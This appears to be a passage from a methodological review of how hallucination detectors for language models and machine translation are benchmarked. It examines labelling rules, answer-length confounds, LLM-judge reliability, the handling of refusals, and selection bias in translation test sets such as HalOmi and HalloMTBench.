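| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

The paper reports that perplexity's AUROC fell by 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584, but this percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is about 31%. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so perplexity still lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

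The labelling rule also changed the detectors' ranking. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, semantic entropy ranked fourth of the six detectors under ROUGE-L and first under the judge. Averaged over the three datasets, all six detectors scored lower under the judge on Mistral, but on Llama three scored lower and three, including semantic entropy and perplexity, scored higher. "Illusion" therefore fairly describes some of the published scores, but not all.

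The difference between the models probably comes from how they word their answers. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often wrote long ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, these figures were 20.9% and 35.8%, and the gap in perplexity's AUROC narrowed to 0.804 against 0.632. For Llama, the same examples made the two accuracy figures almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

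#### The human check

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The paper reports how closely each rule agreed with them, using a figure that matches Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.723 and ROUGE-L 0.142. Agreement among the annotators themselves was 0.799.

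Both rules caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. They differed in precision, which was 0.736 for the judge and 0.401 for ROUGE-L. These figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, in which each rule caught 67, the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE-L flagged 100. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE-L as precise but prone to miss hallucinations, which is the reverse of its own table.)

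The researchers deliberately selected many cases on which the two rules disagreed, so the precision figures do not describe ordinary answers. ROUGE-L did less badly on the full set of answers, where its precision against the judge's labels averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama across the three datasets. In the same comparison, the raw ROUGE-L score separated correct from incorrect answers better than BERTScore did, with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.878 against 0.730 to 0.769. Much of the problem with ROUGE-L may therefore be the 0.3 cut-off.

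### Answer length as a detector

When ROUGE-L was used to label Mistral's answers as right or wrong, answer length predicted the labels better than every real detector on all three datasets. Length had an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.817 for EigenScore, the best detector. With the judge's labels, length averaged 0.644 and semantic entropy 0.712. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length carries some information, but using ROUGE-L made it look much more informative than it is. The effect was weaker on Llama. Without example answers in the prompt, length still had the highest average AUROC under ROUGE-L, at 0.790, but with them it trailed five of the six detectors.

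The paper also tried the average length of ten sampled answers and the variation in their lengths. It concludes that such simple measures rival or exceed semantic entropy. "Rival" is more accurate, because no length measure beat semantic entropy on average when the judge supplied the labels. With those labels and example answers in the prompt, average length scored 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, and variation in length scored 0.751 on Llama, compared with 0.773. Both length measures scored better than EigenScore in these comparisons.

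Some detectors seem to measure length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. A high correlation makes length an obvious baseline to compare a detector with, though it doesn't prove that the detector measures nothing else.

Perplexity's correlations with answer length are harder to explain, because they were positive on Llama (0.84) and negative on Mistral (−0.42). ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so perplexity should have looked good on Llama and worse than chance on Mistral, yet its AUROC on NQ-Open was above 0.7 for both. No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5. The researchers may have used each score in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, which could explain both results. If so, Mistral's 0.852 could mean that ROUGE-L mostly marked its low-perplexity answers wrong, and perplexity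 used in the normal direction would have scored 0.148.

In a further experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding facts. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.843 to 0.919. The model's accuracy had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the effect of length on the measurement.

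### When a rule and a detector share a bias

Mistakes in labelling do not always favour one detector over another. Santilli and colleagues prove that if the mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, they only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1),$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, $a$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. All detectors shrink by the same factor, so with enough data the better detector still comes out ahead.

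This no longer holds if the labelling rule and the detector respond to the same irrelevant feature. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong, and half of each group are long. Length then has nothing to do with truth, and a detector that scores answers by length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling rule marks every long answer wrong and labels the short ones properly. It labels 75 answers wrong, of which 50 are long, and 25 correct, all short. The length detector ranks the 50 long answers above the correct ones and ties on the other 25, which gives

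$$\frac{50 + 0.5 \times 25}{75} = 0.83.$$

A perfect detector would also score 0.83 on these labels, because it would give low scores to the 25 long answers that the rule wrongly rejected. The benchmark would therefore give the same score to a perfect detector and to one that ignores whether answers are true.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect using eight detectors, seven labelling rules, four models and four datasets. Baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive under word-overlap and embedding rules, but came last under an LLM judge and under AlignScore. The LLM judge and AlignScore also agreed best with human annotators, who checked 450 answers. Sequence probability is especially prone to this bias because it falls with every added token.

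A rule and a detector might share features besides length. For example, unusual words could make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with the reference. A probe can learn a rule's bias directly because it is trained on labels that the rule produced. If the same rule labels the test answers, the probe gets credit for reproducing the rule's mistakes.

A researcher could also pick whichever rule makes a new detector look best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measures how much this would help by counting how often each detector ranks among the top three. Perplexity ranked there in 12.5% of the tests when labels were averaged over several LLM judges, and in 44.4% with the most favourable rule. For semantic entropy, the share rose from 12.5% to 33.3%.

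### How reliable are LLM judges?

The case against ROUGE-L depends on the judge being better, and several studies have checked this on simple questions. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that people disagreed with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on fewer than 6 of 100 answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of metric on text from 37 models and found that language-model judges, particularly GPT-4, performed best overall.

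A judge that agrees closely with people can still skew the results if its errors mostly go in one direction. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models grade answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The best judges had chance-corrected agreement of about 0.88 with people, compared with 0.96 among people, but still gave some models accuracy scores up to 5 points away from the human ones. Most were lenient, tending to accept an answer when in doubt.

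GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge also depended on the type of mistake. It correctly rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were incomplete. For a question about the Tudor monarchs, an incomplete answer might say "Edward" and "Mary" without the numbers that identify them. Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to trivia questions, and some occasionally rejected an exact copy of the reference answer.

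Newer judges can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's judgements with human labels for 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the two agreed on 95.3%. GPT-5 mini accepted only 4 of the 873 wrong answers but rejected 83 of the 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

#### Missing from the reference or contradicted by it

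Valjakka and colleagues found a reason for much of this strictness. They used 900 answers that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Human annotators marked an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. The researchers then gave LLM judges two kinds of prompt. In one, they asked whether the reference supported the answer. In the other, they asked whether the answer was factually correct and explained that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily false.

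| Labelling rule | Correct answers marked wrong (of 499) | Wrong answers marked correct (of 401) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict entailment | 468 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-offs | 48 | 197 |
| BERTScore, best cut-offs | 128 | 127 |
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 54 | 58 |

(The counts are totals over the three models.)

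With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. It applied the instruction literally, much as the entailment model did, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 mostly accepted answers with true additions under either prompt. A more capable judge therefore does not guarantee better labels if the prompt sets the wrong criterion. Making the prompt more detailed did not help, but removing the extra details from answers reduced the share of correct answers that the judge rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%.

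The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. With a one-word reference, a cut-off of 0.07 accepts any answer of up to 27 words that contains that word, so the rule does little more than check whether the reference appears in the answer. Even then, it accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

#### Variation between judges

Different judges can label the same answers differently, and so can the same judge on another run. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that with a single judge, this variation alone can give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than that. The paper recommends computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved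 the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

Averaging judges' verdicts cannot correct a bad reference answer. The researchers found obvious faults in most of the TriviaQA questions on which judges disagreed most. One question is which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland" and other names for a district in Scotland. Another is what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat".

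A judge can also share a bias with a detector. If the same language model both labels the answers and supplies a P(True) score, it may make the same mistake in both roles, which would make the detector look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

### Refusals

A model that replies "I don't know" has not given the right answer, but it hasn't made a false claim either. Papers deal with such replies in different ways:

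- *The Illusion of Progress* and *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) count refusals as hallucinations. The second paper does so because its aim is to find a correct answer whenever one exists.
- *CHORD* (2026) groups refusals with correct answers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) does the same for questions about things that do not exist, where admitting ignorance is the right response.
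- Li and colleagues exclude refusals from OpenHalDet.
- *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports them as a separate category.

Whether refusals count as hallucinations can change a model's hallucination rate considerably. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. If refusals counted as hallucinations, both rates would be 61.2%.

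For detectors, the effect depends on how they score a refusal. When the prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* included example answers, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. It answered about 1,054 correctly and 1,864 incorrectly, so refusals made up 27% of the supposed hallucinations. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.73 at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If it also gives refusals high scores and separates them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.95, its overall result is

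$$0.73 \times 0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.95 = 0.79.$$

If the model refuses in every sample, a detector that looks for disagreement between samples may give the refusal a very low score. If its AUROC on refusals were 0.2, its overall AUROC including refusals would be 0.59. When refusals are excluded, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.73.

Excluding refusals is usually better for comparing detectors, since users can see a refusal without a detector's help. But papers should still report the number of refusals next to the AUROC. If a model declines all the hard questions, the remaining set of answers may be easier or harder. The number of refusals can also vary widely for a single model. Without example answers in the prompt, Llama refused only 139 of the same NQ-Open questions.

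Studies also have to recognise refusals correctly. Some search for set phrases. The list in *HALoGEN* (2025) includes "I don't", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* checked a similar list by hand and found that the list also matched an ordinary answer about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". LLM judges can be more accurate. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), people agreed with Gemini on all 200 replies it had sorted into refusals and hallucinations.

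Human raters also make systematic mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) asked models some questions that lacked necessary information, and many models asked for clarification. The study's rules classed such replies as abstentions, but the raters often labelled them incorrect. The two raters both labelled 19 of these replies and made the same mistake on every one, so their agreement looked excellent. An AI-assisted audit later changed 247 labels to abstentions, and the researchers replaced the results they had already released.

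## How are detectors tested on machine translation?

A translation can go wrong in several ways, and only some of them are hallucinations. Researchers therefore use two tests. One checks whether a detector ranks translations by overall quality, and the other checks whether it finds the rare ones that professional translators have marked as hallucinations. A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other.

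### Mistranslations, hallucinations and omissions

A German sentence used by Guerreiro and colleagues shows the difference between these errors. It says that mobile phones can apparently do everything except wash clothes and vacuum. Their system first translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which is a hallucination because it has nothing to do with phones. A later attempt ended with "everything except on laundry and dustproofing", where "dustproofing" is a mistranslation of the German word for vacuuming. If the translation had stopped after "everything", it would have contained an omission, because part of the source would have been missing.

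For *HalOmi*, a test set covering 18 translation directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) gave translators three questions for deciding whether a wrong word is a mistranslation or a hallucination. Does the wrong word belong to the same general category of meaning as a word in the source? Are the two words connected in meaning in some other way? Can the translator think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other? If all three answers are no, the word is hallucinated.

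The translators also graded severity by counting words:

- A word-level hallucination or omission involves one or two words. One Spanish translation turned "Bye," into "Hasta luego, amigo", and the translators marked "amigo".
- A partial one involves at least three words but not the whole sentence. The source for one omission said that the discovery of a tomb in 1922 had made its occupant a celebrity, and added that the tomb was almost undisturbed. The translation left out the second part.
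- A full one involves everything except perhaps one or two words. The system translated "Oh" into Spanish as "Why don't you do it?"

Most full hallucinations in the set are also full omissions, because a translation about something else leaves out the source's content. The grades don't measure harm, so an invented "not" would count only as a word-level hallucination, even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

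### Ranking by quality and finding hallucinations

The first kind of test uses translations of ordinary text, often from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. A quality metric such as COMET rates each translation, and researchers calculate how closely the detector's scores follow the ratings, for example with PRR. Vashurin and colleagues test their detectors on WMT data this way. WMT (2026) has one task for predicting each segment's quality score and another for detecting segments without errors.

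In the second kind of test, translators mark the hallucinations, and AUROC measures whether the detector ranks them above everything else, including ordinary errors.

The two results can differ partly because hallucinations are rare. Suppose 997 of 1,000 translations have COMET scores spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, and the other three are hallucinations with scores of 0.4.

| | PRR | AUROC for hallucinations |
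|---|---:|---:|
| Detector 1 ranks the three hallucinations as most suspicious and orders the rest at random | 0.02 | 1 |
| Detector 2 orders the 997 perfectly but ranks the three hallucinations as least suspicious | 0.82 | 0 |

Three hallucinations in a thousand translations barely affect average quality, so Detector 1 gets almost no credit for finding all of them. The example is extreme, but its hallucination rate is realistic. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.2 to 2% for text similar to a system's training data, and they expected a good system to be at the low end on clean text.

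The metric may also miss a hallucination. COMET compares a translation with the source and a human reference translation, while its variant COMET-QE uses only the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE detected ordinary errors about as well as COMET, but detected less than half as many hallucinations. One explanation they cite is that developers train such metrics mostly on data without very bad translations. If a ranking test used COMET-QE's ratings, a detector could score lower for correctly flagging a hallucination.

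Some researchers have used low quality ratings in place of hallucination labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) took Romanian–English translations that people had rated from 0 to 100, and labelled the 567 rated below 25 as hallucinations and the 3,134 rated above 85 as sound. A check of some low-rated translations found clear hallucinations, which occurred partly because the system's training data was noisy. But leaving out translations rated between 25 and 85 makes the task easier, since the detector never has to distinguish a hallucination from a mediocre translation.

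### The German–English test set

Before 2022, researchers usually provoked hallucinations instead of searching for them, by adding noise to the source sentences or the training data, or by giving a system text from an unfamiliar field. Many then used an automatic score to classify translations as hallucinations. One rule flagged a translation if it had less than 1% overlap with the reference translation on chrF, a measure that compares short strings of characters. Guerreiro and colleagues found that this rule flagged only two of about 1.3 million translations of clean text.

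The researchers drew their own test set from the same 1.3 million translations. To produce these, they trained a small German–English system on two-thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs, removed poor-quality pairs from the remaining third, and had the system translate what was left. They then scored the translations with ten methods. For each method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 0.4%. The methods overlapped on many translations, which left 3,415 for professional translators to label.

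The translators distinguished three types of hallucination. In the published counts, 118 were fully detached from the source, like the sentence about the friendly staff. Another 90 were strongly detached, meaning they kept some connection to the source. One source sentence was a complaint that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm, which the system translated as a statement that the hotel was in the centre of Stockholm, near the station. The other 86 repeated words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

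These add up to 294 hallucinations, or at least one for every 4,400 translations in the pool. Later papers give different totals. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) counted 323 hallucinations in the same 3,415 translations, and 29 fewer ordinary errors. Vasileva and Sim took 380 examples from the three categories. The translators could give a translation more than one label, so the totals probably differ because each paper handled the overlaps differently.

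Two translators labelled the same 400 examples. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 on full detachment and 0.86 on repetition, but only 0.45 on strong detachment. A detector's apparent mistakes on strongly detached translations may therefore include cases on which translators would disagree.

#### What the first comparison found

Guerreiro and colleagues compared how many hallucinations each method caught when it flagged roughly the worst 0.4% of translations. Sequence log-probability did best among the methods that work without a reference translation, and about as well as COMET, which needs one. They divide it by length, so it ranks translations exactly as perplexity does. Methods designed for hallucinations were often worse. One flagged translations that repeated phrases more often than the source did. It had no false positives, but it found only 32 of the 86 repetitive translations.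 Another flagged any low-quality translation that the system had also produced for a different source. Of the 47 translations it flagged, 10 were hallucinations, 19 had ordinary errors and 18 were correct.

Repetition across the dataset also limits what a good score can show. Vasileva and Sim found that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears as a translation 104 times, and thought the data looked synthetic. But the translation system had probably learned some stock sentences, perhaps from hotel reviews. Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different sentences among the fully detached translations. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long phrases that were common in the training data.

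104 copies of one sentence are much weaker evidence than 104 different hallucinations. If the translators marked them all as hallucinations, a detector that recognised only this sentence and gave everything else the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.66, compared with 0.70 for COMET-QE.

### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale and colleagues used the same test set in 2022 to try two new ideas. The first was to measure how much the system relied on the source sentence. A method called ALTI estimates how much each source token contributed to each token of the translation. Summing these contributions over the source tokens, then averaging over the translation's tokens, gives a score that should be low when the system ignores the source.

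The second idea was to compare the meanings of the source and the translation with a separate multilingual model. One detector uses LaBSE to turn each sentence into an embedding and measures how similar the two embeddings are. Another uses an entailment model, fine-tuned on the XNLI dataset, to estimate the probability that the source implies the translation and vice versa, then multiplies the two probabilities.

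| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached only | Precision when catching 90% of all hallucinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.661 | 14.2% |
| COMET (needs a reference) | 0.834 | 0.877 | 19.2% |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 | 13.9% |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 0.849 | 0.987 | 12.5% |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.909 | 0.987 | 24.1% |
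| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 0.985 | 25.9% |

Most of these detectors easily identify fully detached translations. Source contribution detects them almost perfectly, but does little better than log-probability on hallucinations as a whole. This may be because the score is an average, so a few invented words have little effect on it if the system based the rest of the sentence on the source.

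Even with LaBSE, finding 90% of the 323 hallucinations would be laborious, because it would have to flag about 1,120 of the 3,415 translations. Log-probability would have to flag about 2,090.

The entailment detector also flagged many incomplete translations. An incomplete translation may follow from the source but doesn't entail all of it, so the product of the two entailment probabilities is low. Flagging these translations helps find bad ones, but it counts as an error in a test where only hallucinations are positives.

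### HalOmi and the problem of one language pair

Dale and colleagues built HalOmi to see whether such results hold for other languages. They used the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation system. Ten of the 18 translation directions are between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, which have plenty of training text. Six are between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which are low-resource languages, meaning they have little training text. The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair the system was not trained on. Professional translators marked hallucinated words in the translation and omitted words in the source.

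The four severity levels, including "none", call for a different form of AUROC. It takes every pair of translations with different levels and counts how often the more severe one has the higher score:

$$1 - \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{pairs with different levels}}.$$

Suppose a detector scores a full hallucination 0.7, a partial one 0.9, and two sound translations 0.2 and 0.8. Of the five pairs whose levels differ, it gets two wrong, because it ranks the full hallucination below both the partial one and one of the sound translations. It therefore ranks three of the five pairs correctly, a score of 0.6. Ordinary AUROC excludes the pair of hallucinations, so it would be three out of four, or 0.75.

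The best detectors scored 0.89 on hallucinations in the high-resource directions and 0.79 in the low-resource ones. The averages over all directions changed much of the earlier ranking. The table's first column shows the ordinary AUROC from the German–English set, and the others show HalOmi's version of it. "Provoked" refers to extra translations the researchers produced by weakening the connection between the source and the output inside NLLB-200.

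| Detector | German–English, hallucinations | HalOmi, hallucinations | Provoked hallucinations | HalOmi, omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
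| Use of each source token (ALTI, reversed) | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

In low-resource directions, LaBSE and the entailment model lost their lead over log-probability. Both are separate from the translation system, and neither was trained on much Kashmiri or Manipuri. On a task combining hallucinations and omissions, the entailment model fell from 0.79 in high-resource directions to 0.52 in low-resource ones, and LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Log-probability fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 because it comes from the translation system itself.

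BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence embeddings, was an exception among the external detectors. It scored 0.85 and 0.79 on the combined task. On hallucinations alone, it matched the best detectors in high-resource directions and beat them in low-resource ones. COMET-QE's failure on German therefore doesn't extend to all quality estimators.

Testing on provoked hallucinations instead of natural ones would have led to a different choice of detector. ALTI did best of the six detectors on provoked hallucinations and log-probability came third, but log-probability did best on natural ones. ALTI's result on provoked hallucinations is not very surprising, because it measures how much the system uses the source, which the researchers had weakened.

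A different detector works best for omissions. It reverses ALTI and measures how much the system used each source token. If the system barely used several of them, the translation probably leaves something out. Log-probability detected omissions only slightly better than chance, presumably because the system can assign a high probability to every word in a shortened translation.

Dale and colleagues attribute the changed ranking to earlier papers' reliance on one language pair. That is probably part of the explanation, but the translation system and the form of AUROC also changed. Differences in the kind of text also complicate the comparison between high- and low-resource languages. The high-resource directions mix edited text with informal comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, while three of the six low-resource directions have only edited text.

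HalOmi is also small, with 144 to 197 translations per direction. At least 3% of the translations in each direction contain hallucinations, which can mean only four or five examples. Each of those examples then has a large effect on a detector's score for that direction, so averages over several directions are more reliable than results for any one.

Language models now compete with the specialised detectors on this dataset. Vasileva and Sim report that *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) found that these models could outperform BLASER-QE in high-resource directions and roughly match it in low-resource ones, without being trained for the task.

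### When detectors choose the test cases

Hallucinations are too rare for researchers to find enough of them by labelling a random sample. If one translation in 4,400 is a hallucination, translators would have to read about 440,000 translations to find a hundred. Other methods require less reading, but each affects the results. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) collected candidates from text unlike its systems' training data and obtained 111 detached hallucinations for English–Chinese and 189 for German–English. That test cannot show how a detector would perform on text similar to the training data.

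Guerreiro et al. and the HalOmi team instead picked most of the candidates using detectors, including some that they later compared. This can make the comparison unfair in two opposite ways.

When a detector is used to choose candidate translations for a test set, the set includes its false alarms, which can lower its score. Suppose there are 1,000 correct translations and ten hallucinations, and two detectors each score every hallucination above exactly 900 of the correct translations, so both have an AUROC of 0.9. Now suppose the test set contains only the ten hallucinations and the 100 correct translations to which Detector A gave the highest scores. Detector A scored all 100 above the hallucinations, so its AUROC on this set is 0. If Detector B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, its AUROC remains about 0.9.

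The opposite bias arises when the detectors used to select test examples miss hallucinations. Few of these hallucinations enter the test set, so missing them barely lowers those detectors' scores. A new detector that could find the excluded hallucinations does not score any higher for it.

Candidates for the German–English set were selected partly with log-probability and COMET-QE, but not with LaBSE, ALTI or the entailment model. Some of the improvement reported in 2022 could therefore come from the selection. In HalOmi, all of these detectors were used for selection, and the newer ones no longer outperformed the older ones. This is consistent with the first kind of bias, but a real difference between languages could also explain it.

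The two detectors that did best in HalOmi, BLASER-QE on hallucinations and reversed ALTI on omissions, were not used to choose its candidate translations. A detector based on unusual attention patterns wasn't used either, but it scored only 0.53 on hallucinations, so being left out of the selection isn't enough to make a detector score well.

Dale and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing translations in three ways. They drew some at random, gave suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, and added those with the worst scores. About a quarter of the roughly 2,900 translations come from the random draw, and the dataset records which method selected each one. Researchers could therefore repeat a comparison on the random part alone, but its 40 or so translations per direction are too few to compare detectors language by language.

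Selection also makes it hard to know how many false alarms a detector would raise in normal use. About 40% of the translations in the German–English set have an error of some kind, and at least one method had flagged even the correct ones as suspicious. Ordinary correct translations should be easier to recognise, so the false-positive rate should be lower. But there are thousands of them for each hallucination, so most warnings could still be false.

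### Translation by language models

General-purpose language models fail in ways that these datasets hardly cover. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had a hallucination rate of 0% on older test sets. Researchers had chosen many of the sentences in those sets because a different system had mistranslated them, so this result doesn't prove that the leading models hallucinate less overall. Even the original German–English system often produced a correct translation when Guerreiro and colleagues had it retranslate a flagged sentence. Translation systems based on language models are more likely to hallucinate than traditional ones, according to *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* by Tang, Chatterjee and Garg.

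Wu and colleagues therefore built a new test set, HalloMTBench, from the models' own failures. It divides them into four types:

- The model leaves the text in the original language, or only paraphrases it there.
- It writes in the wrong language, such as Chinese when the user asked for Japanese.
- It adds invented information. One Chinese translation of "I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" stated that the box came from the shopping site Tmall.
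- It repeats words or phrases, sometimes after a correct translation.

The first two types are failures to follow the instruction and would not fit the older idea of hallucination as a translation detached from its source. There is no category for omissions.

#### Hard cases and everyday rates

To find examples, the researchers used four commercial models to translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three language models screened these, and any translation that at least two of them labelled a hallucination went to professional linguists, who checked and classified it. This left 5,435 hallucinations, about one in 3,000 of the original translations.

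Wu and colleagues then gave the source sentences of these 5,435 cases to 17 models. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33%. The paper gives the highest rate as nearly 58% in one place, but in another it reports 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small open model.

These rates apply only to sentences on which at least one of the four original models had already failed. In the large pool, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. The benchmark shows only that top models often fail on these selected sentences, but a trade-press article, Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, reported more broadly that even top models "continue to hallucinate frequently" when translating.

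HalloMTBench is also better suited to testing translation models than detectors. Every translation in it is a hallucination, so researchers can use it to measure how many hallucinations a detector catches, but not how many false alarms the detector raises. They can't calculate AUROC unless they add translations without hallucinations, and the difficulty of the test then depends on which ones they add.

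The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of invented additions and on nearly all cases of the other types. But the linguists checked only translations the judges had already flagged, so the agreement doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judges missed. All three judges are also among the 17 models being evaluated, so each helped grade its own translations.

A detector's overall catch rate would also depend on which model produced most of the examples, because models make different kinds of errors. Among GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations, 69% were in the wrong language, and a simple language-identification program could catch most of those. Among Qwen3-Max's, 69% were invented additions, and detecting these requires comparing the translation's meaning with the source's. The cases are also spread unevenly across languages, with 1,025 for Portuguese and only 51 for Chinese.

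#### A larger test set

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labelled data with a dataset of 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, about 8,000 to 10,000 for each pair. Professional translators marked the exact hallucinated words. HAT has roughly fifty times as many samples per language pair as HalOmi has per direction, which should allow much more precise comparisons within one language, depending on how many samples contain hallucinations.

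HAT has separate training, development and test sets, so researchers can train a detector and choose its threshold without using the test data. Chatterjee and colleagues report baseline results for both automatic translation metrics and language models, which lets researchers compare quality estimation with direct judgement on the same labels.

Another dataset, *SiniticMTError* (2026), marks translation errors of all kinds in Sinitic languages, the family that includes Mandarin. The language models tested on it had limited precision, but the dataset doesn't single out hallucinations, so this result is more relevant to error detection in general.

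### Are helpful additions errors?

A good human translator sometimes adds words to help the reader, which translators call explicitation. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, found that newer language models do it too. One Italian translation expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". Another turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". They consider these additions good, unlike inserting North Korea into a sentence that named no country.

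Benchmarks differ in which additions they count as hallucinations. In HalOmi, the translators marked two words as hallucinated when a Spanish translation expanded "Speaker of the House" to refer to the "House of Representatives". Vasileva and Sim would probably call that explicitation, since it resembles their example of "DOJ" becoming "Department of Justice". Wu and colleagues told their judges to flag only specific factual information that is absent from the source. Under that rule, an expanded abbreviation should be acceptable, but it is less clear whether Al's shop would be, because the source never states what Al owns.

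According to Vasileva and Sim, the right label may depend on the type of text, the client's instructions and the intended audience. A detector given only two isolated sentences has none of this information.

Detectors have trouble with short additions of either kind. Neither log-probability nor LaBSE gave the expanded "House" a suspicious score. Its average log-probability was −0.39 per token, higher than the −0.74 for a correct translation that Dale and colleagues show beside it, and its LaBSE similarity to the source was 0.96.

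Vasileva and Sim matched the words of the source sentence with those of its translation and flagged any two or more consecutive words in the translation that had no counterpart. On data from WMT, this caught all 54 translations with unwanted material, with a precision of 0.89. Most of the 54 were refusals or comments, such as a reply that "1/3" needed no translation into Japanese. The researchers found these cases among the lowest-rated translations and took their sound examples from the highest-rated, so the test left out most of the difficult ones.

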